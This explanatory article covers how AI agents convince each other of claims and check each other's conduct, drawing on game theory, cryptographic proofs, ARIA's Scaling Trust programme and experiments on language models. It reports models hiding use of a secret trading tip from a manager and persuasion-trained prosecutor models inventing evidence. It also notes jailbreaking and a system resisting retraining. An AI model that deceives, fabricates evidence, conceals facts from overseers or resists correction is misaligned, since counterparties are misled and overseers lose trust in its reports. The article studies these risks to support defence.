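# How AI agents can convince each other of claims and verify each other's actions

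## What one agent can know about another

An AI agent is a system that pursues goals by choosing actions and exchanging messages. Most current agents run on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text. Most also act for a person or organisation, called the agent's principal. When agents with different principals deal with each other, each has to convince the other of its own true claims, and to find out whether the other agent's claims are true and whether that agent is acting as it says. *Scaling Trust* (2026), the founding document of a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), combines both tasks in one question about agents: "Can they successfully convince others or securely evaluate others actions?"

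Suppose a buyer's agent has to purchase a batch of machine parts, and a supplier's agent offers one. The supplier's agent says that the parts passed a load test and that, if the deal goes through, it will run an agreed defect-prediction program on the factory's sensor readings for every later batch. The buyer's agent cannot see the laboratory or the factory's computers. Here the supplier's agent is the sender, the agent that makes a claim, and the buyer's agent is the receiver, the agent that decides whether to believe it. The roles reverse when the buyer's agent says that a competitor has quoted a lower price.

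A false claim can arise in several ways. The supplier's agent may have misread the laboratory's report, its principal may have given it a doctored report that it passes on in good faith, or the agent itself may be lying. The buyer gets the same bad parts whichever of these happened, so a cautious designer plans for the worst case, an adversarial agent that will say or do whatever serves its goal, even if that harms the receiver. Such an agent may forge documents, report only the favourable results, open many accounts to vouch for itself, or behave well only while somebody is checking. It may also tell the truth when that serves its goal. A designer can plan for such an agent without believing that most suppliers are dishonest, but a receiver that demands proof of everything will turn away honest suppliers that have none.

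### Facts, past actions and promises

The sentence "the parts passed the test" combines a claim about the parts with a claim about what the laboratory did, and the buyer's agent would check the two claims differently.

The supplier's claim that the parts can bear a load of two tonnes is about the world. The parts still exist, so the buyer can take a sample and repeat the test. The supplier's honesty then hardly matters, as long as the supplier does not pick the sample.

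"The laboratory ran the agreed test on this batch last Tuesday" is a claim about a past action. The buyer can only examine traces of that action, such as a log, a signed report or a video, and has to judge how hard they are to fake. Physical actions are difficult to verify this way. ARIA considers it an open research problem to verify that a sensor reading is authentic or that a manufacturing process took place as claimed, and one contest it is considering would require entrants to prove cryptographically that a robot performed a particular physical action. Computation is easier to verify, because the buyer can in principle run the same program on the same inputs and compare the results. But a correct computation is useless if the sensor readings it used were invented, so the buyer also needs evidence that the readings are real.

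When the supplier's agent says it will run the program on future batches, it is making a promise, so the buyer has nothing to retest and no trace to inspect yet. The buyer can look at the supplier's incentives, its record, and anything that limits its ability to break the promise. A commitment is an arrangement that binds an agent to a future action in a way that others can verify. Once the date has passed, the buyer needs a different sort of check, because the claim is now about a past action. Promises to delete data can be very hard to check at that stage. ARIA gives the example of a person who shares their financial history with a lender and wants to know that the data are gone after the lender has made its decision. The lender can show that it wiped one disk, but showing that no other copy exists is much harder, so useful safeguards have to be in place before the person shares the data.

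### How much evidence is enough

An agent that receives a claim can seldom be certain that it is true. The agent has to work out how probable the claim must be to justify acting on it, and how much the available evidence raises the claim's probability.

Suppose that accepting a true claim gains the buyer G, that accepting a false one loses it L, and that walking away is worth zero. If the buyer's agent gives the claim a probability p, then accepting is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average. This is above zero when

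p > L / (G + L).

Suppose a good batch earns G = 10 and a bad batch, which stops the production line, costs L = 90. The threshold is then 90/100, or 0.9. It would be 0.99 if L were 990 and 0.5 if L were 10. The right standard of proof depends on the stakes, so a receiver with one fixed standard will be too strict about small purchases or too lenient about large ones.

Bayes' rule gives the effect of evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

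odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a message or test result is if the claim is true than if it is false. If seven in ten batches on this market are sound, the buyer's agent starts with a probability of 0.7 that a batch is sound, which is odds of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. To reach a probability of 0.9, which is odds of 9, it needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of at least 9/2.33, or about 3.9.

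Now the supplier's agent sends the message "the parts passed". A supplier with sound parts would send it, and so would a supplier with failed parts if it wants the sale and fears no penalty. The message is equally probable either way, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 2.33. The buyer's agent should not change its belief, and should decline. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that are free to send and that nobody can check. Repeating the message does not help, and neither does arguing for it eloquently, to the extent that a language model can write an equally fluent case for bad parts.

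The supplier's message alone is evidence only if some suppliers with failed parts would admit the failure. If a fraction h of them would, the ratio becomes 1/(1 − h), which reaches 3.9 when h is about 0.74. The buyer could therefore act on the supplier's word alone if roughly three in four suppliers with bad parts admitted it, but that is a high rate to expect from people trying to sell something.

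A document is stronger evidence when liars find it hard to produce. Suppose that 95% of suppliers with sound batches can send a signed laboratory report, and that 20% of suppliers with failed batches can send a convincing fake. The ratio is 0.95/0.20 = 4.75, which raises the probability that the batch is sound to about 0.92, and the buyer accepts. If forgery gets easier and the 20% becomes 30%, the ratio drops to about 3.2 and the probability reaches only 0.88, which is too low for the buyer to accept. Increasing the 95% would make little difference. Even if every supplier with a sound batch had a report, the buyer could tolerate fakes from at most about 26% of suppliers with failed batches.

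Evidence that barely clears the threshold also adds little value. Without evidence, the buyer declines and earns zero. A perfect retest would let it buy the sound batches and refuse the rest, for an average gain of 0.7 × 10 = 7 per offer, before the cost of the test. If it relies instead on the report, which 20% of bad suppliers can fake, it gains an average of 6.65 from sound batches and loses 5.40 on bad ones, which leaves 1.25. Better checking also helps honest suppliers, because they lose the sale whenever they cannot set themselves apart from dishonest ones.

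Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only when the pieces of evidence are independent given whether the claim is true. Two laboratory reports with a ratio of 2 each give a combined ratio of 4, which would be enough here, but if the second laboratory copied the first, its report adds nothing. A more serious problem is that an adversarial sender can change the ratios. If buyers start to accept a certain kind of report, forging it becomes more profitable, so the rate of fakes in past data will likely understate the future rate. Cryptographic proofs address this by limiting the chance that a false claim is accepted, whatever the sender tries, so the receiver doesn't have to guess how the sender will behave.

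### Persuasion, deception and coercion

Persuasion means changing another agent's behaviour by giving it information, arguments or framings that it takes into its reasoning. It can be honest, as when a supplier's agent sends a genuine laboratory report. Deception means changing another agent's behaviour by causing it to believe something false. This can be done using only true statements. For example, a supplier might test ten batches and send only the report on the one that passed, leaving the buyer to conclude that the others passed too. Coercion means changing another agent's behaviour by threatening or imposing costs.

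The acceptance rule helps distinguish coercion from information and deception. Information and deception change p, the probability that the receiver gives to the claim, while coercion can change the payoffs and leave p the same. Suppose that the supplier also controls spare parts that the buyer needs. Its agent threatens to withhold them unless the buyer takes the batch, and going without them would cost the buyer 30. Walking away is now worth −30 instead of zero, so the threshold falls to (90 − 30)/100 = 0.6. A buyer's agent with p = 0.7 will accept, although it expects to lose 20 on the deal. It has learned nothing new about the batch, and weighing the evidence about the batch more carefully would not have protected it.

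Doubt about the threat might protect the threatened agent, since a threat is a claim about a future action. The supplier may not want to lose its spare-parts business, so it may be bluffing, which would be both coercion and deception. But any mechanism that makes an agent's promises believable can also make its threats believable. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) warned in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that some of the capabilities agents need for cooperation are closely related to those they need for coercion.

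Manipulation is influence that works against the receiver's interests through deception, pressure or flaws in its reasoning. Agents that run on language models have a flaw of their own because they take in both evidence and instructions as text. If the buyer's model treats a sentence in a message from the supplier's agent as an order to approve the purchase, the probability and the payoffs play no part in the decision. ARIA therefore counts conversation with outside parties as an attack surface, and names both persuasion and jailbreaking, which means using wording that gets a model to break its own rules.

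### Who has taken up the problem

Economists, cryptographers and security engineers worked on parts of this problem long before language models. Dafoe and colleagues set out a research agenda for AI agents with four capabilities that agents need to cooperate: understanding one another, communicating (which includes overcoming mistrust and deception), making commitments, and building institutions such as norms and legal systems. They argued that studying agents with purely common interests would not be enough, since trust and deception become problems only where interests partly conflict. In one of their examples, a driver waiting for a parking space is blocking the road, and would let the drivers behind pass if they could credibly commit not to take the space.

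In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) classified deception under information asymmetries, threats and extortion under commitment and trust, and social engineering at scale under security. They also argued that agents that serve their principals faithfully can still end up in conflict if the principals want different things. A supplier's agent that is perfectly loyal to the supplier may therefore mislead the buyer. They also noted that developers build and test today's systems in isolation, although those systems will soon have to deal with each other.

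ARIA's programme is trying to build the missing tools. The first version of ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, from November 2025, already included the question about convincing and evaluating as part of negotiation, the step at which agents with separate security policies agree on a shared one. ARIA is betting that work on coordination can proceed separately from making agents capable and loyal, even with "stupid" and "misaligned" agents. That seems right for some of the tools, since a signature is valid whatever the signer's motives. It is less clear for the agent that has to decide when to insist on a signature, because a clever counterpart may persuade it not to ask for one.

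ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) describes a £49.8m programme that funds fundamental research, open-source tools and an Arena in which agents compete under attack. The programme runs for three years. ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026) set aside about £10m to build and run the Arena, and the call for proposals announced a further £8m as an initial prize pool. One of the programme's preparatory projects, at the University of Cambridge, worked on cryptographically verifiable supply chain data, which is very close to the buyer's problem.

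Ordinary contestants in the Arena will get one score for utility, meaning how well they complete their task, and another for security, meaning how well they respect the policies they were given, such as a ban on leaking data. Red teams will enter only to make other agents break their policies. ARIA uses both scores because an agent that never interacts with anybody leaks nothing but is useless. Similarly, a buyer's agent that refuses every offer avoids losing 90 but misses any chance to gain 10. The two scores may not clearly distinguish deception from ordinary incompetence, though. A buyer's agent that believes a lie and takes a bad batch may have kept to every security policy, so its mistake would lower only its utility score.

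The plan has grown more ambitious since the spring. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* now describes a physical space in the UK where agents will run organisations in a small economy, make payments, operate machines and sell real products while red teams look for weaknesses. ARIA is building it with Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo Design. In March 2026 ARIA planned to launch in October, but *Scaling Trust* now gives early 2027 as the opening date, so the Arena has no competition results yet.

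## When an interested agent's word or evidence can be believed

How much to believe a message from the supplier's agent depends on what a supplier with worse parts would have sent. Economists study this with games between a sender that knows something and a receiver that has to act on it. They look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing its own strategy alone and the receiver interprets each message based on what senders actually do. The receiver therefore allows for the sender's interest in the outcome. The games differ mainly in what the sender can show. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) distinguishes a cheap-talk sender, which can send the same messages whatever the truth is, from a sender with evidence, which can send some messages only when they are true.

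### Messages that cost nothing

In the earlier example, the supplier's bare claim that the parts passed told the buyer nothing, because the supplier wanted the sale whatever their condition. Such a claim can be somewhat informative when the two sides' interests partly overlap. Suppose the buyer is deciding how many parts to order, and should order more if the quality is high. The supplier would like a somewhat larger order than is best for the buyer, but not an unlimited one, because a buyer stuck with poor parts would send them back. Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed games of this kind, and *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) sets out the simplest version in full.

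Suppose the quality ω is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer chooses an order a and loses (a − ω)², so its ideal order is ω. The supplier loses (a − ω − b)², so its ideal order is ω + b, where b is the supplier's bias.

Full honesty is not an equilibrium. If the buyer believed every reported number, a supplier with quality 0.5 and bias 0.1 would report 0.6. If the buyer learned to subtract 0.1, the supplier would report 0.7, and so on until the reports reached the top of the scale. There can be an equilibrium with vaguer messages, in which the supplier says only which interval the quality falls in and the buyer orders the average for that interval.

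This works only if a supplier exactly on the boundary between two intervals doesn't care which one it names. Take neighbouring intervals of lengths ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ that meet at t. The buyer's orders are the midpoints, t − ℓ₁/2 and t + ℓ₂/2, and the boundary supplier's ideal order, t + b, has to lie halfway between them:

t + b = t + (ℓ₂ − ℓ₁)/4, so ℓ₂ = ℓ₁ + 4b.

Each interval is therefore longer than the one below it by 4b. If N intervals fill the whole scale, then

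Nℓ₁ + 2bN(N − 1) = 1.

Since the lowest interval must have a positive length, N intervals are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) is below 1.

With b = 0.1, this expression is 0.4 for two intervals and 1.2 for three, so the supplier can use at most two. The lower interval has length (1 − 0.4)/2 = 0.3. The supplier can say "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", and the buyer orders 0.15 or 0.65. A supplier at exactly 0.3 would like an order of 0.4, halfway between the two orders. Longer messages or better arguments can't convey more detail. A bias of 0.01 would allow seven intervals, while a bias of 0.25 or more allows only one, so the buyer learns nothing. Because the intervals get longer towards the top, admissions of low quality are more precise than claims of high quality.

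Two intervals is also only a ceiling. There is always another equilibrium in which the supplier babbles and the buyer ignores it.

The supplier's average loss is 0.041 in the two-interval equilibrium, but would be 0.01 if it could tell the exact truth and be believed. The buyer's average loss would fall from 0.031 to zero. Both would gain if the supplier could commit to telling the truth, so an honest agent has reason to give up something for a way to prove what it says.

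People tend to communicate more information than the theory predicts. Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite laboratory work by Cai and Wang (2006), in which subjects sent less information as interests diverged, but still more than in the most informative equilibrium. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) describes a supply-chain experiment by Özer and colleagues (2011), in which a manufacturer privately knew a demand forecast and a supplier chose how much capacity to build. Manufacturers with higher forecasts reported higher numbers, and suppliers who received higher numbers built more, although standard theory predicts that suppliers will ignore these reports. An AI agent trained to win sales may not share people's reluctance to mislead.

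### Signals that cost a liar more

Spence (1973) explained how a sender can be believed if it does something that takes money or effort. In his example, workers get an education to show employers that they are capable. This works if education is harder for less capable workers.

In the buyer's case, let B be what a supplier gains from being believed. Sending the signal costs c(sound) if its parts are sound and c(bad) if they are not. Only the honest supplier finds the signal worth its cost if

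c(sound) < B < c(bad).

Suppose a sale is worth 6 to the supplier, and the signal is a 500-hour endurance run on parts that the buyer picks from the batch. A supplier with sound parts pays 2 for machine time. A supplier with bad parts would have to rebuild the batch to get through the run, at a cost of 8, which is more than the sale is worth. A buyer who sees a completed run can therefore conclude that the parts are sound. If both kinds of supplier could instead buy a certificate for 4, both would buy it and the buyer would learn nothing. At a price of 7, neither would buy it. An expensive proposal is therefore no evidence of sound parts if it costs a dishonest supplier just as much.

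Signals of this kind use up resources even when everyone ends up being honest. In a version of Spence's game in *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (2025), an able worker is worth 2 to a firm and a less able one is worth 1. The able worker keeps 1.5 after paying for the education that distinguishes them. If nobody studied, the firm would pay everyone the average, 2 − p, where p is the share of less able workers. Able workers would therefore be better off without the signal whenever p is below one half. Similarly, in a market with few bad suppliers, honest suppliers may spend more on demonstrations than they would lose by being treated the same as the bad ones.

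Language models can destroy a signal by making it easy to produce. A careful, tailored job application used to take effort, and *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) models a labour market in which only the more able workers found that effort worthwhile. It estimates that employers highly valued such signals before language models arrived. In a simulation of the extreme case, a market without any signals, hiring was far less meritocratic. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (2024) gives the example of a professor who writes recommendation letters. In equilibrium, the reader considers a letter with probability 2/3. If an AI agent can help the professor write strong letters, this falls to 1/6, and even the professor ends up worse off, because the professor can't commit to not using the agent.

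A long, well-argued technical dossier from the supplier's agent is weak evidence, because AI can generate one with little effort. The buyer's agent should look for evidence that still requires the supplier to commit resources, such as machine time, physical samples or money that the supplier forfeits if the parts fail.

### Evidence that can be withheld but not forged

Now suppose an independent laboratory grades each batch from 1 to 5, with every grade equally likely, and the buyer pays a price equal to the grade it expects. The supplier's agent can't alter the signed report, but it can withhold it. Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981) showed why withholding the report would not help.

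If every supplier stayed silent, the buyer would expect the average grade and pay 3. Suppliers with a 4 or a 5 would earn more by showing their reports, so they would. The suppliers still silent would have grades of 1, 2 or 3, which average 2. The buyer would therefore pay them 2, and the supplier with a 3 would disclose. With only grades 1 and 2 left, the buyer would pay 1.5, and the supplier with a 2 would disclose too. Only the supplier with a 1 has nothing to gain from disclosure, so the buyer can infer its grade from its silence. Economists call this unraveling. The buyer learns every grade without being able to demand the reports, because it treats silence as bad news.

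Dye (1985) found that the argument for full disclosure depends on the buyer knowing that a report exists. A supplier can prove what its report contains, but it usually can't prove that it has none. Suppose there are ten suppliers, five of which never had their batch graded, for reasons unrelated to quality. The other five have one grade each from 1 to 5. If the suppliers with a 1 and a 2 stay silent, the buyer faces seven silent suppliers, five with an expected grade of 3 and two with bad reports. Their average is (15 + 1 + 2)/7, or about 2.57. The supplier with a 2 therefore does better by staying silent, while the supplier with a 3 still discloses. The two suppliers with bad reports gain from being mistaken for ungraded ones, and the ungraded suppliers lose some money because they can't prove they have no report.

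As reports become more common, suppliers have less reason to hide bad ones, but some still do. If nine in ten suppliers had a report, silence would be worth about 1.71, so suppliers with a 2 would disclose and those with a 1 would still gain from keeping quiet. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes this as a common theme of the literature: unraveling fails when the receiver is unsure how much evidence the sender has and the sender cannot prove that it has none. A buyer can reduce that uncertainty by checking a list of every batch the laboratory has graded, if the laboratory publishes one. A supplier on the list can no longer pass for one without a report.

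The cost of disclosing can also keep agents silent, an argument that *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) traces to Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983). *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that a cost rules out full disclosure only if it is large enough to offset the benefit of disclosing. Suppose again that every supplier has a report, and that sending it costs 0.6. A supplier with a 2 would keep 1.4 after disclosing. If the buyer assumes the worst about silence and pays 1, that supplier discloses. If the buyer expects both 1s and 2s to be silent and pays 1.5, the supplier stays silent, and the buyer's expectation is correct. Both outcomes are equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what the buyer assumes about silence. At a cost of 1.2, the supplier would keep only 0.8 after disclosing, so it would stay silent even if the buyer assumed the worst.

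Suppliers can withhold more information when the buyer makes a yes-or-no decision than when the buyer sets a price. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) notes earlier findings that discrete decisions may prevent full unraveling. If the buyer accepts any batch with an expected grade above 2.5 and every supplier stays silent, the buyer expects a 3 and accepts, so no supplier has a reason to show anything.

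### Tests that the sender designs

In the cases so far, the report already existed, but often the supplier also chooses which test to run. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked how much the supplier can gain from that choice alone if it must announce the test in advance and report the result honestly. They called this Bayesian persuasion.

Their example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whatever the truth. The judge wants the right verdict, and both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. With no further evidence the judge acquits everyone, and with a perfectly accurate investigation the judge convicts 30%. *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy* (2025) uses as its illustration a scheme that gets the prosecutor more convictions than either. Out of 100 defendants, the investigation returns "guilty" for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. A flagged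 defendant is therefore guilty with a probability of one half, which is just enough for the judge to convict all 60. The prosecutor could flag slightly fewer innocent people to make the judge strictly prefer convicting.

The judge fully understands the test and reasons correctly. Bayes' rule requires only that the judge's beliefs average to the prior, and they do, because a 50% chance of guilt for 60 defendants and zero for the other 40 averages to 30%. Yet the investigation makes the judge's verdicts no more accurate, since 70 of the 100 are correct and acquitting everybody would also have given 70.

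A supplier can choose a test that leads the buyer to accept bad batches. Suppose seven in ten batches are sound, and the buyer accepts a batch only if it is at least 90% likely to be sound. The supplier picks a test that passes every sound batch and about 26% of bad ones. Out of 100 batches, about 78 pass, and about 90% of those are sound, so the buyer accepts them all. It gains 700 on the sound batches but loses about 700 on the bad ones, which an accurate test would have avoided. The supplier may truthfully advertise that its test has never failed a sound batch, but the buyer needs to ask who chose the test and how many bad batches would pass it.

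The buyer should also ask how many tests the supplier ran. In the prosecutor's game the sender cannot hide a result, but *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) studies a sender whose first test is public and whose later tests the receiver sees only if the sender discloses them. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), the sender privately chooses both which tests to run and which results to show. Suppose a sound batch passes a test 95% of the time and a bad batch passes 20% of the time. One pass is then as strong as the signed report was earlier, and enough for the buyer to accept. If the supplier could secretly have run the test twice, a bad batch had a 36% chance of at least one pass. The likelihood ratio then drops from 4.75 to about 2.8, and the probability that the batch is sound is 0.87, which is too low to justify buying. With five tries it is 0.78. The buyer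 therefore has reason to insist that the laboratory register each test before running it.

A sender has to know what the receiver believes to design a test that only just convinces the receiver. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers a prosecutor who knows only that the judge convicts 40% of defendants, so the share of guilty defendants could be anywhere from 20% to 70%. The prosecutor's safest plan is to assume 20% and flag every guilty defendant and a quarter of the innocent ones. If the true share is 30%, a flagged defendant has a 63% chance of being guilty, so the judge now gains something from the test. The judge gains because the prosecutor didn't know the true share, which suggests that a buyer's agent should be careful about revealing its own estimates and thresholds.

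In *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of its research agenda, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asks an open question about AI senders: whether a receiver that knows an AI system is trying to deceive it could get more information by limiting the form of the system's message. AISI also notes that most economic models take the sender's preferences as fixed, whereas a developer can change an AI system's preferences by training it on its earlier behaviour, and a system that knows this may try to avoid the change.

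### Language models as senders

The theory assumes that senders work out their best strategy. *Information Bargaining* (2025) tested five language models on 62 persuasion settings with known theoretical answers, and only two, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, came close enough to the theory to be used in the main experiment. Newer models may do better, but a model can know the equilibrium and still fail to play it.

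Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested this with the order-size game described above. They told each of eight models the quality, the bias and both sides' payoffs, and asked it for a single message to the receiver. The bias ranged from 0 to 0.12. In some prompts they told the model to maximise its own payoff, and in others they stressed honesty. They collected 39,569 messages.

The models usually stated the quality plus their bias, and they did not use intervals. A quality of 0.50 and a bias of 0.12 would produce something like "0.62". At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of this sum. Anyone who knows the bias can subtract it to recover the quality. On a scale from 0 for no information to 1 for full revelation, the messages scored 0.96 at a bias of 0.01 and 0.82 at 0.12, while the most informative equilibrium would score 0.53 and 0.18. These averages leave out Llama-3.3-70B,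 which broke the required format in 16% of its messages. Telling the models to maximise their payoff made almost no difference.

Some models could produce the equilibrium when the prompt gave the correct number of intervals. Gemini 3.5 Flash then stated a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages and GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%, while the four models without extended reasoning almost never did. The formula is standard enough that the successful models may have memorized it. When the prompt gave an impossible number of intervals, GPT-5.5 nearly always accepted it, and only Gemini 3.5 Flash regularly stated the true partition instead, in 9% to 35% of messages.

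This doesn't show that the models are honest. The receiver was a statistical procedure fitted to each model's messages, so it learned to correct for the exaggeration, and against such a receiver the interval strategy would have left the sender worse off than a transparent report. The researchers say their results don't show what the models would do when vagueness benefits the sender. A buyer's agent that believed the stated number would order exactly as much as the supplier wanted.

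There is some evidence that language models can reveal too much even when vagueness would help them win. In the Chameleon game, every player except the chameleon knows a secret word. The informed players have to show each other that they know the word without giving it away to the chameleon. In *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (2025), language models in the informed role were good at spotting the chameleon but gave such clear clues that it could work out the word. The informed models won fewer than 6% of games, except when Qwen3 models played on both sides.

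Other experiments found models more willing to conceal. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) put two open models, Gemma and Qwen, in the position of a trading agent that has acted on a secret tip about a merger. The agent reports to a manager and must then say whether it had received non-public information before the announcement. When the manager did not already know about the tip, the preference for concealing it was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen, even though no money depended on the answer. The size of the effect varied with the framing. At least in these two models, the chance to mislead someone itself made concealment more attractive.

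Training can push a sender much further. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, built a courtroom game from 1,221 historical trials at London's Old Bailey. A small Qwen3 model, as prosecutor, had to argue from a fixed list of evidence. A larger Qwen model, as juror, reported its probability of conviction after each of three exchanges. The researchers rewarded the prosecutor almost entirely for how far it moved the juror. After 100 training steps against a juror that began at 10%, the average shift in the juror's probability had grown from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4-billion-parameter prosecutor and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8-billion one. Invented pieces of evidence rose from about one per game to more than six. The trained models also invented evidence in games about selling houses and giving nutrition advice, which they had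 not trained on.

In equilibrium, a juror that knew about this training should have stopped believing the prosecutor. But the researchers trained only the prosecutor, so the juror couldn't learn from being misled. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how a reward for persuasion changes senders than about how gullible receivers are. Misrepresentation, invented evidence and logical appeals were all among the tactics most strongly associated with belief shifts, and the reward did not distinguish between them. As training went on, the prosecutors became worse at recognising invented claims as false when the researchers asked them directly, so a buyer's agent can't assume that evidence is accurate just because the sender sincerely vouches for it. Wei and colleagues got the best balance between persuasion and honesty by combining guidance on acceptable tactics, a few clean demonstrations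 and a penalty for misconduct in the reward.

How models mislead also depends on what the receiver can check. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) tested five models in MixTalk, a game about job applications, insurance claims and used cars. The sender knew 12 or 24 attributes, half of which the receiver could verify, but the receiver could make only a few checks. Each claim slightly reduced the sender's payoff, and the sender was penalised if a definitive check contradicted a claim. The researchers then reran one pairing, with Grok 4.1 Fast as sender and GPT-5-mini as receiver, under two other sets of rules. With no deduction for claims and no checks, invention and exaggeration rose sharply. When the receiver automatically learned the truth about anything the sender disclosed, invention largely disappeared, and Grok left out the unfavourable attributes instead.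 A seller in the disclosure game does the same if it expects the buyer not to treat silence as a bad sign.

### Language models as receivers

The receivers in MixTalk mostly did not hold omissions against senders. Mahmud and colleagues measured pessimism as the amount by which a receiver's guesses about omitted attributes fell below their prior average, weighted by importance. Unraveling depends on that number being large. In the 12-attribute game, it was between 0.03 and 0.10 for the five models. In the 24-attribute game, Kimi K2 Thinking, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini treated omissions as uninformative, with pessimism between −0.02 and zero, even though senders left out at least half of the attributes by weight.

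Complete suspicion would also have been a mistake, because claims cost something and an omission could be innocent, as when a supplier has no report to share. Receivers did react to omissions. Gemini 3 Flash left out the most as a sender, which made receivers more pessimistic and sceptical and hurt its results. But if a receiver's guesses stay at the prior average, an interested seller has good reason to hide defects.

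Models that did well as senders in these tournaments tended to do badly as receivers. Kimi K2 Thinking was among the best senders and the second-worst receiver, and Gemini 3 Flash showed nearly the opposite pattern. So a company that picks its negotiating agent for its success in selling may get a poor buyer. GPT-5-mini had a different weakness, disbelieving true claims more often than the other models. The researchers improved the Grok receiver's checking by capping its budget for checks and adding to its prompt statistics on how often the tournament's best receivers had checked each attribute. In the larger game, its verification costs fell by 18.7% and its average payoff rose by 6.5%, with no loss of accuracy.

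Even ideal checking would not stop all lies. In a bluffing game in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), a player gains 4 by challenging a bluff and loses 2 by challenging a true claim. Challenging yields a gain on average if more than a third of claims are bluffs, so in equilibrium exactly a third of the claims worth challenging are bluffs. If there were fewer, nobody would challenge and bluffing would become safe. Language models varied considerably in how they played.

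The theory also assumes that receivers respond only to information. *Information Design With Large Language Models* (2025) separates the signal from its framing, which is wording that moves a receiver's belief in a way that may not follow Bayes' rule. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) suggests that how far a message moves a receiver depends heavily on which model receives it. In its experiments, DeepSeek-R1 argued for claims on contested topics, and the receiver's movement was measured on a seven-point scale of support. A single message moved Llama-3.1-8B by 0.23 points on average, Qwen2.5-7B by 0.71 and Mistral-7B by 1.48. Over three rounds the gap narrowed, with shifts of 1.27, 1.06 and 1.81. The receivers may have started from different positions, which would explain part of the gap, and all three are small models from before 2026. Unlike in Bayesian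 persuasion, the sender did not have to commit to a test before arguing its case. The results therefore show how easily receivers yield to argument, but provide little evidence about whether they would see through a badly chosen test.

More recent and much stronger models can make the opposite mistake and doubt an honest agent. In *Four Bridges* (2026), one of four agents knows which room is deadly and can warn the others or mislead them. In the 79 games where the informed agent was honest, many of the 237 uninformed agents voiced doubts about its warning, including 84% of those running on Claude Opus 5 and 65% of those on GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the agents that voiced doubts, 44% entered the deadly room, compared with 21% of the others. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 75% and 10%. The doubts may not have caused all of these deaths, but the researchers ruled out one other explanation for the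 link, that agents doubted the warning because the group had already assigned them to the deadly room. Agents assigned to that room were less sceptical than the rest.

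## Proving a claim to a weaker checker

A buyer that weighs evidence has to estimate how often a dishonest supplier could produce the same evidence, and a clever supplier can make that estimate wrong. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985) showed how a conversation can provide a guarantee instead. In an interactive proof, the sender of a claim (the prover) must back it under a fixed protocol by answering questions from the receiver that checks it (the verifier). The prover may lie and may have unlimited computing power. The verifier follows the protocol honestly, but it has limited computing time and could not settle the claim alone. It can choose its questions at random, so the prover can't prepare for them.

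Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, state the standard definition with two error rates, here called c and s:

- Completeness: if the claim is true, an honest prover gets the verifier to accept with probability at least 1 − c.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, the verifier rejects with probability at least 1 − s, whatever the prover does.

The proof system is valid if c + s is below 1, where c is the maximum probability that the verifier rejects a true claim from an honest prover, and s is the maximum probability that it accepts a false claim. This condition allows large errors, but the verifier can shrink them by repeating the protocol with fresh random choices. When the verifier accepts, the likelihood ratio in favor of the claim is at least (1 − c)/s.

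### Telling two graphs apart

Suppose the supplier's agent charges for a new wiring plan and claims that it isn't just the old plan with the terminals renumbered. Mathematicians call such a plan a graph, a set of points with lines between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if renumbering the points of one produces the other. The agent could prove that two plans are isomorphic by sending the renumbering. Proving that they are not isomorphic is harder, because twenty terminals allow about 2.4 billion billion renumberings, and nobody has found a short certificate that works for every pair of non-isomorphic graphs.

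Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson (1991) found a way for the supplier's agent to convince the buyer's agent that two plans differ in more than how their terminals are numbered. The buyer's agent secretly flips a coin to pick one of the plans, renumbers that plan's terminals at random and sends the result to the supplier's agent, which has to say which plan it came from.

If the plans differ, a supplier's agent with enough computing power can compare the shuffled plan with both originals and always answer correctly. If they are the same, the shuffled plan is equally likely to have come from either one, so the agent can only guess, and it is right half the time however much computing power it has. With a new coin flip each round, the chance that it guesses correctly 20 times in a row is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million.

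The buyer can set the number of rounds to suit the stakes. Two rounds give a likelihood ratio of 4, just above the 3.9 the buyer needed in the earlier example.

All of this depends on the coin staying secret. If the supplier's agent could read the buyer's memory or predict its random numbers, it would answer correctly every time and the 20 rounds would prove nothing.

### Proofs that reveal nothing else

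The buyer's agent already knows the right answer to each of its questions, so it learns from the supplier's answers only that the plans differ. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff made this idea precise. A proof is zero-knowledge if a weak program, called a simulator, could produce conversations that look the same as real ones without talking to the prover. The verifier could then have computed alone anything it learns from the conversation, except that the claim is true.

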